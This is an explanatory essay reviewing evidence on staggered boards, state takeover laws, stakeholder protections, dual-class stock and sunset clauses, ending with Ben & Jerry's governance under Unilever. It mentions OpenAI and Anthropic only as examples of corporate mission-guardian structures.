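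*Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) describes how Alma Cohen and Charles Wang used the two rulings as a natural experiment. If investors thought that staggered boards reduced value, the first ruling should have raised the share prices of affected companies and the second should have lowered them again. The two rulings together are more informative than either alone, because unrelated news could produce the same pattern only by favouring these companies the first time and hurting them the second. Reverse causation is also unlikely, since the companies had adopted staggered boards long before the rulings and had no say in them.

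Cohen and Wang (2013) concluded that investors regarded staggered boards as reducing the value of the affected companies. Amihud and Stoyanov (2017), in *Do staggered boards harm shareholders?*, found that this conclusion depended on a small number of shares. The results lost statistical significance when they excluded a few penny stocks, or companies worth less than $10 million, or shares that did not trade on an exchange. There is a good case for excluding such shares, because they trade rarely and their prices can jump for trivial reasons. Amihud and Stoyanov also found no significant effect in an alternative sample.

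Cohen and Wang (2017) replied that their results remained significant in a wide range of further tests designed to address these objections. The exchange leaves the finding in doubt but does not refute it. A natural experiment removes the problem of companies choosing their own boards, but researchers must still decide which companies to include, and that decision seems to matter a good deal here.

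Even if Cohen and Wang are right, their result shows only what investors believed over a few weeks. Investors may have been wrong about the long-term effects, and those who expected an appeal to succeed would have reacted only mildly to the first ruling. Nor can the rulings be used to test whether directors manage differently with less protection, because the protection was back before they had time to change anything.

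### A law in Massachusetts

Massachusetts provides a much longer test. In 1990 the British company BTR made a hostile bid for Norton, a manufacturer incorporated in the state. The legislature responded by imposing staggered boards on every public company incorporated there. A board could opt out, but it could opt back in at any time, so the protection was available even to companies that kept annual elections.

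Mick Swartz examined share prices at the time and found no significant overall effect on companies that did not already have staggered boards, when legislators introduced the law or when they passed it. But those with no other takeover defences in their charters lost 16 percent of their value. Investors evidently did not expect the law to benefit companies.

Daines, Li and Wang studied the following years in *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (2017, still being revised in 2021). Wang is the same Charles Wang who had found the opposite sign in Delaware. They matched each Massachusetts company that the law had newly protected with a company incorporated elsewhere that was in the same sector, had the same kind of board in 1990, and was similar in age, assets and valuation. They then compared how the two groups changed between 1984 and 1997.

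Economists call this design a difference in differences. Suppose the Massachusetts companies had an average Q of 1.40 before the law and 1.80 after it, while the matched companies went from 1.40 to 1.60. The Massachusetts companies rose by 0.40 and their matches by 0.20, so the estimated effect of the law is the difference, 0.20, or 14.3 percent of the starting value. Those levels are invented, but Daines and colleagues do report an average gain of 14.3 percent over the seven years after the law.

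The newly protected companies also spent more on equipment and research, obtained more patents, had those patents cited more often by other inventors, and became more profitable. These changes occurred mainly at young companies and those that invested heavily in research, especially if Wall Street analysts followed them. Institutional investors with large, stable holdings bought more of their shares. These results fit Stein's theory that managers under threat neglect long-term projects.

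Technology companies did well in the 1990s, and many were in Massachusetts, so the gain might have come from the boom. Daines and colleagues found that the two groups had not been diverging before 1990. They also looked at Massachusetts companies that already had staggered boards and so should have been little affected by the law. If the state's economy were responsible for the gain, these companies should also have gained relative to their matches, but they did not.

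Cremers, Litov and Sepe had used the same law in their 2017 paper and reported that Massachusetts companies gained more than similar companies elsewhere. Daines and his co-authors report that this gain appears only in the average for all Massachusetts companies, not among those whose boards the law changed. This is troubling because two studies of one law should agree about the companies it affected. The later study has the stronger design, with closer matching and more checks, but the disagreement suggests that the result depends on which companies are used for comparison.

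Share prices did not rise immediately in 1990, which is also hard to reconcile with a later gain of 14.3 percent. Investors may have needed to see years of new products and profits before they recognised the benefit, which is plausible if such companies are hard to judge from outside. Otherwise, part of the gain must have come from something the matching did not control for.

Daines and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to all companies. In separate data on large American companies from 1990 to 2007, they found that staggered boards were associated with a higher Q at young companies that outsiders found hard to value, and with a lower Q at mature ones. This comparison is an ordinary cross-section, so it is open to reverse causation, and they say their study "cannot cleanly resolve" the dispute over mature companies.

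### What each side can still claim, and what would decide it

Critics of staggered boards can still say that investors dislike them at mature companies, and that nobody has shown convincingly that abolishing them did any harm. The Delaware rulings give these critics some causal evidence, though it depends on disputed choices about the sample. But they can no longer attribute the whole gap in Q between companies with and without staggered boards to the boards themselves, because much of it appears to come from the kinds of company that adopt them.

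Defenders of staggered boards have the better natural experiment, from Massachusetts, and it supports protection for young, innovative companies. They also have some evidence that staggered boards are worth more to companies with important partners. Their claim that companies in general lose value by giving up a staggered board is much weaker, because it rests largely on a period when the biggest companies were losing ground anyway. Amihud and colleagues conclude that the average effect is too small to detect and conceals gains at some companies and losses at others, which fits most of these results.

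Researchers could settle part of the dispute with data they already have. Cremers and his co-authors checked by hand when each company changed its board, and Catan and Klausner developed a way to compare companies of the same size. If companies that dropped their staggered boards after 2003 lost value over three years compared with others of similar size and research spending, the defenders' result would be much harder to dismiss. If the loss disappeared, the right-hand column of the table would be far less convincing.

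The effect of staggered boards on mature companies has to be tested differently. The number of S&P 500 companies with staggered boards fell from 300 to 54 between 2000 and 2020, according to Daines and colleagues, but the companies and their shareholders chose those changes. A cleaner test would require a law that imposed or abolished staggered boards at many established companies, left similar companies alone, and stayed in force for years. Maryland's statute, which resembles the Massachusetts one, has attracted far less attention.

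Neither test would show whether bonding caused any gain. To find out, researchers would have to track the company's share price and also check whether suppliers invested more, customers signed longer contracts or employees stayed longer after a change in the law made the board harder to remove.

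## Do protected boards keep their promises to stakeholders?

Under the bonding hypothesis, takeover defences should reassure a company's customers as well as its employees. Suppose a carmaker could redesign an engine around a part that only one small company makes. The redesign would cost $5 million and save $2 million in each year that the company supplies the part. If there is a 50 percent chance at the end of each year that a new owner will drop the part, the carmaker can expect two years of savings, worth $4 million, so it keeps its old engine. If takeover defences cut that chance to 25 percent, it can expect four years of savings, worth $8 million, and the redesign is worth doing.

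### Defences at newly listed companies

Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2015), in *The bonding hypothesis of takeover defenses*, tested this idea on companies going public. These companies have had little time to get into trouble and adopt defences in response, so reverse causation is less of a worry than in studies of older companies. They found that companies adopted more defences when they had important business relationships to protect, such as with large customers, suppliers and strategic partners, and that companies with more defences had longer-lasting relationships. Cremers, Litov and Sepe's finding that staggered boards add more value at companies with a large customer is consistent with these results.

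These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show a board keeping a promise that had become expensive. A relationship can last for years simply because both sides profit from it. Defences might also lengthen relationships by preventing takeovers, even if customers don't know about them, whereas the hypothesis requires customers to notice the defences and invest more because of them.

Jonathan Karpoff had earlier co-written a less favourable account of the same decision. *Takeover Defenses of IPO Firms* (Field and Karpoff, 2002) found that managers tended to adopt defences when they were highly paid, owned few shares and faced weak oversight from other shareholders. The defences made a later acquisition less likely but did not raise the price when one happened. Field and Karpoff concluded that managers were protecting themselves at other shareholders' expense. Both accounts could be true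 of the same company, because a founder may want a staggered board both to reassure a customer and to keep her job.

In a later paper, Johnson and colleagues found that the relation between defences and firm value reverses as companies age. They attribute this to the defences' benefits and drawbacks changing over time while companies rarely remove them. A staggered board that helped a company win its first large customer may remain after the company no longer needs to reassure anyone.

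### What directors asked for when they sold

Directors who sell a company give up control over how it will treat its employees, suppliers and neighbours. If they want the buyer to protect those people, they have to negotiate those protections as part of the sale. More than thirty American states have constituency statutes, which allow directors to weigh stakeholders' interests when they consider a sale.

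Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2022), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, studied more than a hundred company sales to private equity firms, made under these laws over two decades. Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to resell them at a profit. They often have strong reasons to cut costs. The researchers read the sale agreements to see what directors had obtained for each group.

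Shareholders benefited substantially from the deals, and so did the executives and directors who negotiated them. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the researchers report that the contracts gave stakeholders very little protection against the risks of private equity control.

The directors could have traded part of the sale price for stakeholder protections. Suppose a buyer will pay $500 million for a company, and a promise not to close any factory for three years would cost the buyer $10 million. The directors could accept $490 million and the promise. Shareholders would lose 2 percent of the price, and a director who owned 1 percent of the shares would lose $100,000.

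A defender of protected boards can reply that directors who ignored employees broke no promise if the company had never made one. The sample also leaves out boards that refused to sell out of concern for their employees. And these directors still needed shareholders' votes, so they were only partly protected.

These points are fair, but they don't justify believing that a board will protect people simply because it can. Shleifer and Summers worried about raiders who would take over against the old managers' wishes and break promises. In these sales, the old managers agreed to hand over control, and the law let them ask for safeguards. An employee who relies on her board's good character is protected only if it holds when a buyer offers a high price.

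Delaware has no such statute, and its law gives directors less room to favour stakeholders in a sale. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes a case study of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk in which Bebchuk, Kastiel and Anna Toniolo argue that Twitter's leaders disregarded stakeholders despite the commitments the company had repeatedly proclaimed. They argue that doing what the law required conflicted with what the company had told its stakeholders, and they do not accuse the leaders of breaching their legal duties.

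*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) argues more broadly against relying on corporate leaders to look after stakeholders. Investors choose the directors, and companies often tie executives' and directors' pay to the share price. Giving these leaders more discretion does not change their incentives.

Part of Bebchuk and Tallarita's evidence concerns a 2019 statement in which members of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, pledged to serve all their stakeholders. They found that the chief executives had generally signed without their boards' approval. *BRT's Stakeholder Capitalism* (2020) argues that the most plausible explanation is that the signatories did not regard the statement as a commitment to treat stakeholders very differently. This is good evidence about that statement, but weaker evidence about a rule that a board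 has formally adopted or that shareholders have written into the charter.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also argue that extra discretion would make leaders less accountable and worse at running their companies. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, they warn that false hopes of voluntary protection would delay laws that could protect people. This last argument is a political prediction, and a company's promise could also make a law easier to pass by showing that companies can afford to comply.

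### Wages and factories under state takeover laws

The sales show what departing directors did for stakeholders. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) studied how managers who stay treat workers when they have less reason to fear a takeover. Thirty states passed business combination laws between 1985 and 1991. Under these laws, someone who buys a large stake without the board's prior approval must wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Many raiders of the 1980s had planned to repay their loans by selling assets, so the laws made hostile bids harder to finance.

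These laws apply according to where a company is incorporated, which is often not where its factories are. For example, a Delaware company and a California company might each own a factory in New York. Both factories face the same local economy, but only the Delaware company gained protection when Delaware passed its law in 1988. If wages then rose faster at its factory, New York's economy cannot explain the difference. The researchers applied this comparison to about 224,000 yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

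The table gives their main estimates. The middle column drops companies in states that never passed such a law, in case they made a poor comparison group. The last column uses only the later years.

| Change after the law | All companies | Only states that passed a law | 1987–95 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | +1.3% | +0.6% (not significant) | +0.7% |
| Share of plants closed or sold each year | −2.5 points | −2.1 points | −1.7 points |
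| Share of plants opened or bought each year | −1.9 points | −2.5 points | −1.4 points |
| Plant's productivity rank in its industry | −1.3 percentiles | −0.8 percentiles | −1.3 percentiles |

The first estimate amounts to about 10 cents an hour on an average wage of $7.61, or roughly $200 a year for a full-time worker. White-collar pay rose more, by about 4 percent, though the data on it are more limited.

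Plant closings and openings changed more, relative to their usual rates. Among 1,000 plants, companies would normally close or sell about 90 a year, and the law cut that to about 65. Some of those roughly 25 plants would otherwise have stayed open under another owner. Companies would normally also open or buy about 65 plants a year, and that number fell to about 46. Jobs at existing plants were safer, but people who might have worked at the plants that were never built lost out.

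Return on capital fell by about 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 21 percent. This estimate shrank to 0.2 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed plants of different sizes to follow different trends. The fall in productivity remained under the same check.

Pay rose, closures fell and profits may have fallen too. These results could mean that managers kept their promises to workers at shareholders' expense, but Bertrand and Mullainathan prefer another explanation, which they call the quiet life. In their account, managers with less to fear avoid difficult work, such as closing an old plant or finding a site for a new one, and pay higher wages to avoid conflict with workers. Companies did not grow overall, although the number of office staff rose by roughly a tenth. The lack of overall growth counts against the view that unchecked managers mainly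 want to expand their companies.

Who received the extra pay also supports the quiet-life explanation. *Do Entrenched Managers Pay Their Workers More?* reports that entrenched chief executives gave extra pay to workers with aggressive unions, senior colleagues and staff who worked near headquarters. A general promise to employees would not favour those who work near the boss. The extra pay was smaller where chief executives had a larger financial stake in the company, presumably because more of the money was their own.

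The bonding hypothesis also predicts that reassured employees will learn more skills useful only to their employer, which should raise productivity. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that productivity fell instead. The decline was largest two or more years after a law passed, so it was probably not just a brief disruption. Defenders can answer that many employees chose their careers before the laws existed, and that trust may take longer to build than the six or seven years that the data cover after most of the laws passed.

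### Did the laws protect anyone?

Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, argue that this method misjudges which companies were protected and when. Thirty-eight states had very strong takeover laws until the US Supreme Court effectively invalidated them in 1982. A study that starts in 1976 and treats every year before a business combination law as unprotected therefore misclassifies many of those years. If wages rose after 1989, a researcher could not easily tell whether they were high compared with the protected years before 1982 or the exposed years after it.

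States also passed other kinds of takeover law in the 1980s, while courts strengthened the poison pill and many companies adopted their own defences. Another problem is that some companies lobbied for the laws, and Greyhound's executives practically wrote Arizona's. For such a company, the law may reflect trouble that was already affecting its pay and investment.

Karpoff and Wittry added these factors to earlier tests of seven outcomes, including return on assets, capital spending and debt. Business combination laws no longer had a statistically significant effect on four of the seven. For five, the effect came mainly from companies that had lobbied for the law. The laws had no significant effect on any of the seven at companies that already had their own defences. Karpoff and Wittry did not retest wages or plant closures, so their criticism weakens Bertrand and Mullainathan's findings without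 overturning them.

The last column of the table addresses part of the criticism. Its data begin five years after the Supreme Court's ruling, so the earlier laws cannot distort the estimates, which have the same direction as before, though most are smaller. The later start does not rule out distortion from the other laws, the companies' own defences or the lobbying. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign of change in wages or productivity in the year before a law passed, which makes it less likely that existing trends explain those results.

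Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, raises a more general problem caused by states passing their laws in different years. The usual method compares companies in a state that has just passed a law with all other companies, including those in states that passed one earlier. Suppose the law raises wages by another 1 percent each year it is in force, and one state passes it in 1985 and another in 1989. In 1990 the law raises wages by 1 percent in both states, so comparing them that year would suggest it had no effect. Bertrand and Mullainathan's estimates of the effect on wages grow over time in this way, so the problem applies to their study.

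When Baker used newer methods that avoid such comparisons, he found little evidence that the laws consistently changed what companies did. He thinks this is because any board could already adopt a poison pill. If he is right, studying the laws cannot show how protected managers treat workers, because the laws added hardly any protection. Karpoff and Wittry, however, think the laws can still provide useful tests if researchers account for the legal background.

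### When a foundation controls the company

A board that outsiders can never replace is a stronger test of whether protected boards keep their promises than a board with a slightly better takeover defence. Foundations and charitable trusts have controlled some large companies for generations, and the people who run them often choose their own successors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines two such companies that also have public investors.

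A trust that funds a school controls the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, with about 80 percent of the votes, enough to choose every director. But the trustees have a duty to keep the school funded, and they would violate it by appointing directors who sacrificed profit for other aims. The company is also an ordinary Delaware corporation whose directors must put shareholders first.

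The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker. The foundation's purposes are to give the company a stable basis, to support medical research and hospital work on diabetes, and to support other scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Fried and Reiter argue that it meets the first purpose simply by keeping control, which deters bidders and activists. The other two purposes depend on dividends, so the foundation, like other investors, wants the company to make money.

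Fried and Reiter therefore expect only minor conflict between mission and profit at either company. They make this point to warn OpenAI's investors against taking comfort from these examples. It should equally worry anyone who hopes a foundation will hold a company to an expensive promise, because Hershey can fund a school for a century without its directors ever having to choose between the pupils and the shareholders.

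The two interests conflicted at Hershey in 2002, when the trustees decided to sell control of the company so that the trust would not depend on a single investment. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, arguing that it would hurt the local community, and the trustees gave up. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that the shares had gained more than 25 percent when the plan became public and lost nearly 12 percent when it ended. The town kept its independent employer because a public official opposed the trustees' plan, and this came at a real cost to investors.

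Novo Nordisk's first purpose could also cost investors money, because a foundation committed to keeping control would turn down a bid well above the market price. Refusing the bid would show a commitment to independence, but patients could not tell from it whether the company would keep a promise to sell them cheap insulin after a competitor had left the market and the price could double.

Other well-known examples avoid the conflict by having no outside investors who want a return. A foundation owns about 94 percent of Bosch, the German engineering group, while a separate trust casts most of the votes. A trust and a nonprofit own Patagonia, the clothing company. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with guardians of a mission that sharply conflicted with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

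Defenders reasonably reply that a successful commitment may prevent the conflict that would test it. If scientists join Novo Nordisk because they trust the foundation not to sell it, their work makes the company more profitable. Mission and profit would then agree partly because the commitment is believable. If so, scientists should stay longer, or accept lower pay, than at similar companies that a bidder could buy, but long-lasting control by itself does not show that they do.

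### How to recognise a promise kept at a cost

A convincing test would need promises that companies made before anyone knew what keeping them would cost, and an event that made breaking them profitable. It would compare companies with and without protected boards that faced the same event. Breaking the promises should carry no legal penalty, since a company facing heavy damages may keep its word whoever sits on the board.

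Suppose hundreds of companies each own an old factory, and some have publicly promised to keep theirs open until 2030. While the factories make money, nearly all stay open, so nobody learns whether the promises matter. Then energy prices rise, and closing any one factory would save its owner $10 million. The figures below are invented to show what a defender of protected boards would hope to find.

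| Factories still open after energy prices rise | Protected board | Unprotected board |
|---|---|---|
| Company had promised to keep it open | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Company had made no promise | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

A promise keeps 40 more factories open in every 100 when the board is protected, but only 10 more when it is not, so protection makes promises more reliable. The bottom row is needed to rule out the "quiet life" explanation, that protected managers keep factories open because they dislike closing them. That would be the explanation if protected boards had also kept 70 of every 100 factories they never promised to keep. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that plant closures fell, but their data cannot separate these explanations because they do not record which plants a company had promised to keep.

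## Who agreed to the protection, and how long should it last?

Even if a protected board kept all its promises, shareholders could object that they had never agreed to protect it. The objection is weaker if the company already had a protection such as a staggered board when they bought their shares, because they could have found out about it and paid less. It is stronger if the company adopted the protection later, after they had paid the full price.

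### The price of weak rights

Suppose a founder owns a company worth $100 million under ordinary rules and wants to sell 60 percent of it on the stock market. She is considering takeover defences that would lead to $10 million of waste. Investors who foresee the waste will pay $54 million for their shares instead of $60 million, so they lose nothing. The founder bears the whole $10 million, because she receives $6 million less for the shares she sells and the shares she keeps are worth $4 million less. She will adopt the defences only if they bring her more than $10 million in other benefits, for instance by winning over a large customer.

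This pricing argument extends Jensen and Meckling's point that a founder who sells shares pays in advance, through a lower share price, for the waste investors expect. If the argument is right, the law has little reason to stop founders from offering shares with weak rights.

The argument fails for a midstream change, a change to a company's governing rules made after outside investors have bought shares. Suppose the founder lists the company under ordinary rules, collects $60 million, and arranges the same defences three years later. The investors lose $6 million and she loses $4 million. If secure control is worth $5 million to her, she is $1 million better off overall, although she and the investors together are $5 million worse off.

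Shareholders must vote on changes to the charter, but in *Limiting Contractual Freedom in Corporate Law* (1989), Lucian Bebchuk argued that this vote is weak protection. An investor with a few hundred shares has almost nothing to gain from studying an amendment. The board also decides what to propose, so it can attach a harmful amendment to something shareholders want. If a reorganisation would bring them $8 million and the amendment would cost them $6 million, they will approve the two together, even though they would prefer the reorganisation alone. Bebchuk concluded that the law should restrict amendments made after a company lists more tightly than the terms it chooses beforehand.

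The shareholder vote has become better protection for shareholders since then. American securities rules have generally required separate votes on separate matters since 1992, and large investors now oppose most takeover defences. A company's directors would probably lose the vote if they asked shareholders to approve a staggered board today, but they could still adopt a poison pill without shareholder approval.

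### Why founders adopt defences anyway

If investors always paid less for shares in companies with harmful charter terms, founders would have good reason to leave those terms out. Robert Daines and Michael Klausner tested this in *Do IPO Charters Maximize Firm Value?* (2001), a study of about 300 companies that went public in the 1990s. They found that takeover defences were common, then checked whether companies used them where they would do the most good, such as where outsiders find it hard to judge long-term projects or where a board could use them to bargain for a higher price. The data did not fit this pattern, and they thought it more likely that managers were protecting themselves.

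Investors vote against defences at companies they already own, yet buy shares in new companies that have them. *Why Firms Adopt Antitakeover Arrangements* (Bebchuk, 2003) offers several explanations. The managers who help to write the charter may own little of the company. In the example, a chief executive with 2 percent would bear only $200,000 of the $10 million loss, and the other early owners would bear most of the rest. Field and Karpoff's finding that managers with few shares adopted more defences fits this explanation. Investors may also concentrate on whether the business will succeed and barely adjust the price for its governance terms. Or the founder may be willing to sell a majority of her shares only if defences protect her position, and investors may still prefer the protected company to one in which she keeps a controlling stake.

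Investors seem to notice the most visible kinds of protection. The CII Research and Education Fund cites evidence that institutions invest less in companies with dual-class stock and invest more when those companies merge their share classes. It also quotes a company's warning in its prospectus that the structure might keep large institutions from buying the shares. When the investment firm Carlyle moved to one vote per share in 2019, it mentioned that it might join indices used for more than $7 trillion of assets. But investors cannot adjust the price for a side agreement they have not found or understood.

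### Dividing the E-index by consent

The E-index gives its six provisions equal weight, whether or not shareholders agreed to them. Cremers, Masconale and Sepe (2016), in *Commitment and Entrenchment in Corporate Governance*, divided the six by whether shareholders must consent. They used data on 2,186 large American companies from 1978 to 2008, excluding financial companies and those with dual-class stock.

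Shareholders generally have to approve a staggered board and supermajority requirements for mergers and for charter amendments. These three provisions make up the commitment index, or C-index. A board can adopt a poison pill or golden parachutes alone, so they are in the incumbent index, or I-index. The I-index also includes supermajority requirements for bylaw amendments. Most boards can change the bylaws without a shareholder vote, and these requirements make it hard for shareholders to reverse what the board has done.

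The table shows the difference in a company's Tobin's Q with and without each provision. The average Q was 1.69. The last column uses a strict test that accounts for how little a company's defences change from year to year.

| Provision | Index | Difference in Q | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered board | C | +0.071 | Yes |
| Supermajority for charter amendments | C | +0.075 | No |
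| Supermajority for mergers | C | +0.027 | No |
| Poison pill | I | −0.034 | No |
| Supermajority for bylaw amendments | I | −0.038 | No |
| Golden parachutes | I | −0.050 | Yes |

Each additional C-index provision was associated with a Q about 3 percent higher, and each additional I-index provision with a Q about 2.6 percent lower, both statistically significant results. Cremers and colleagues argue that a board that protects itself is probably serving its own interests, while shareholders who agree to protect the board are committing themselves to be patient. This would explain why the full E-index, a simple count of all six provisions, is misleading. It had no statistically significant relation to Q when the economists compared each company with its own past.

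All six signs fit the theory, but only staggered boards and golden parachutes pass the strict test on their own, and both results have other possible explanations. Amihud and colleagues suspected that golden parachutes were a symptom of worried managers. The staggered-board result comes from the kind of comparison that Catan and Klausner criticised for wrongly attributing the decline of the largest companies to the dropping of staggered boards.

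The timing adds to this second doubt. Neither index had a significant relation to Q between 1978 and 1993. The C-index result comes entirely from 1994 to 2008, when each provision was associated with a 5.2 percent higher Q. Cremers and colleagues suggest that boards had so much power before the mid-1990s that they did not need further commitments from shareholders. That is plausible, but the valuations of the largest companies also rose and fell during the later period.

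Other evidence suggests that the value of protection may not depend on consent. Massachusetts imposed staggered boards without asking shareholders, yet Daines and colleagues found that the newly protected companies gained value relative to similar companies elsewhere. Cremers and colleagues also found that both kinds of provision were more favourably related to value in industries with more productive workers. They infer that the need to reassure employees can justify even protection that the board adopted alone. If so, employees care much more about whether the protection will hold than about who approved it.

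The division by consent is also not always clear. If a company's charter requires a supermajority to amend the bylaws, its shareholders have accepted that rule as much as they have accepted a staggered board. When a company lists with a staggered board already in its charter, outside investors agree to it only by buying the shares, so the strength of their consent depends on how well they understood what they bought.

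### Defences that outlive their usefulness

Consent also affects how long a protection lasts. A board can quickly withdraw a poison pill, but removing a staggered board from the charter usually requires approval from both the board and the shareholders. The C-index therefore measures how hard a company's defences are to remove as well as who agreed to them.

*The Lifecycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses* (Johnson, Karpoff and Yi, 2021) followed 2,283 companies that went public between 1997 and 2011, recording their defences each year until 2014. The companies had an average of 2.4 of the six E-index provisions when they listed. An additional defence was associated with $23 million more in company value at listing, but $41.5 million less among companies that had been listed for at least ten years. The relationship turned negative about four or five years after listing.

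Johnson and colleagues think that defences do more good at young companies because such companies depend heavily on their founders and on a few relationships, such as with a large customer. As a company matures, sales to large customers and having a founder as chief executive add less to its value. Investors also put a lower value on its cash and on acquisitions outside its main business, which Johnson and colleagues take as a sign that protected managers have become more costly. A company that could easily drop its defences would do so at this stage, but 93 percent of the companies never removed one.

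The reversal appeared only at companies with at least two of the three C-index provisions. These companies were also less likely to remove a defence. Shareholder consent may make a commitment more credible at first and harder to escape later for the same reason.

The averages could have changed because companies left the sample, since 45 percent of the original group had been acquired by 2014. To check this, Johnson and colleagues looked only at the 544 companies that lasted ten years. Companies with more defences had a higher Q at listing. The relation had almost disappeared after four years, and after ten years companies with more defences had a lower Q. Some of the early decline may be a return to normal after inflated first prices, especially as 409 of the original companies listed in 1999, during the technology boom. But a return to normal would remove the early advantage without, by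 itself, turning it into a disadvantage.

These results help explain Bebchuk's puzzle. Investors could reasonably buy shares in a new company with a staggered board and vote to end the staggered terms ten years later. The price at listing should reflect the harm expected in later years, so investors either thought the early benefits outweighed that harm or did not foresee it.

The reversal is harder to reconcile with the claim that older companies also gain from staggered boards. Cremers and colleagues describe the companies in their 2017 study as more mature than newly listed ones, yet found that value tended to rise after a company adopted a staggered board and fall after it dropped one. Their estimates come from companies that changed their boards, while Johnson and colleagues found the sharpest reversal at companies that never changed their defences. The two groups may differ in ways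 that neither study measured.

### Founders who keep control forever

Johnson and colleagues also excluded companies with dual-class stock, where duration matters most. A staggered board delays a determined majority of shareholders by about a year, but a founder whose shares carry most of the votes can keep control for life and perhaps leave it to her children.

Suppose one shareholder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. If she owns 30 percent of the shares when the company lists, she has 81 percent of the votes and bears $30 of every $100 the company wastes. If she then sells until she owns 10 percent, she still has 53 percent of the votes but bears only $10 of the waste. Her control is just as secure, but she has much less reason to use it well.

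Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue that even if the case for a founder's control was sound at the start, it weakens as the founder and the business change. A founder's special insight may be very valuable when the company is new, but her skills may fade or the business may change so that someone else could run it better. She may refuse to give up control even when doing so would benefit the shareholders as a group. Suppose ending her control would add $100 million to the company's value. If she owns 10 percent of the shares, she would gain $10 million. If control is worth $20 million to her, she will keep it, and the other shareholders will miss out on $90 million.

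Pricing does little to prevent this. If investors expect to lose $100 million in thirty years and want a return of 10 percent a year, they will take less than $6 million off the price today. A strict defender of the pricing argument would reply that this is the correct price for a loss that far away, and that people who buy the shares later will pay less too. But a founder who pays so little for permanent control has little reason to ask whether ten years would be enough.

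Studies of how valuations change as companies age broadly support Bebchuk and Kastiel. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that dual-class companies were valued more highly at listing than similar companies with one class of shares, but lost this advantage over roughly the next six to nine years. *Sticking Around Too Long?*, by Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely, found that mature dual-class companies had lower valuations and had become less efficient and less innovative than comparable companies.

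These comparisons are still between companies that chose their own structures. Founders who give up their extra votes take their companies out of the dual-class group, and those who refuse may be the ones who gain most from control at others' expense. The average valuation of the remaining companies could therefore fall even if no company got worse. The evidence justifies suspicion of permanent control more than it supports any particular time limit.

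### Three kinds of sunset clause

A sunset clause ends a protection on a set date, or when a set event occurs, unless the company renews it. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that dual-class stock lapse after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the controller vote to extend it.

**A fixed date** is the easiest time limit to understand, and investors can take it into account when they buy shares. It works only if the board cannot renew the protection alone. A poison pill usually has an expiry date, but the board can adopt a new pill the next day.

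The main difficulty with setting an end date is that partners stop relying on the protection well before then. In the earlier example, a carmaker can redesign its engine around one small company's part and save $2 million for each year of supply. Suppose the redesign now costs $7 million, and the chance that a new owner will drop the part is 25 percent at the end of each protected year and 50 percent at the end of each year after the protection lapses. The table shows what the carmaker can expect to save.

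| Years of protection left | Expected savings |
|---|---|
| None | $4.00 million |
| 1 | $5.00 million |
| 3 | $6.31 million |
| 4 | $6.73 million |
| 5 | $7.05 million |
| Permanent | $8.00 million |

The redesign is worth doing only if at least five years of protection remain, so under a ten-year clause the supplier could win this customer only in the first five years. A cheaper redesign would need less time. An expiry date therefore does the most harm to the large, slow investments that defenders of protection most want to encourage.

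**An event** can match the reason for the protection more closely. If a founder has extra votes because of her talent, those votes can end when she dies, retires or sells most of her shares. But she often controls whether the event happens. If she would lose her extra votes by retiring, she has a reason to stay in office after she stops being useful. If they end when her stake falls below 10 percent, she can stop selling at 11 percent. In 2016 Sumner Redstone, then in his nineties, still controlled about 80 percent of the votes at the media company Viacom while relatives and associates fought in court over his mental capacity. A clause that ended his control only at his death would not have helped the other shareholders then.

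**A renewal vote** lets shareholders use what they have learned since the company listed, so nobody has to guess years in advance how long the protection will be useful. But it gives the decision to the people the protection is meant to restrain. If an expensive promise comes due just after the vote, shareholders can escape it by letting the protection lapse, and anyone relying on the promise will anticipate this. Shareholders have also voted overwhelmingly to remove staggered boards, so if they had to vote to renew one, it would probably expire then, as it would under a fixed end date.

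A company could reduce this problem by holding the vote long before the protection ends. Suppose the protection has six years to run, and shareholders vote every year on whether to add another year. If they refuse, five years remain. A carmaker that redesigned its engine just before the vote would still expect to recover its $7 million. But shareholders who had rightly lost confidence in the board would also have to wait five years for the protection to end.

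## What happened when companies let mission guardians override investors

A renewal vote lets shareholders end a protection just when it becomes expensive. A company can prevent this by giving some decisions to people its investors did not choose. Fried and Reiter call these people mission guardians if they may override investors for the sake of the company's mission. The three cases Fried and Reiter know of are Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Jesse Fried is not a wholly detached observer, because he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes their paper covers.

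### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through dual-class stock after selling shares to the public in 1984. They paid livable wages and campaigned against a growth hormone given to cows. By 1999 the shares had fallen nearly 50 percent from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company.

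To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to share control of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever would appoint the chief executive, who ran the business and its finances, while a board of eleven looked after the social mission. Unilever filled two of the seats. The other nine directors came at first from the old board and chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. Unilever therefore could not change the majority of the board, even though it owned every share in the company.

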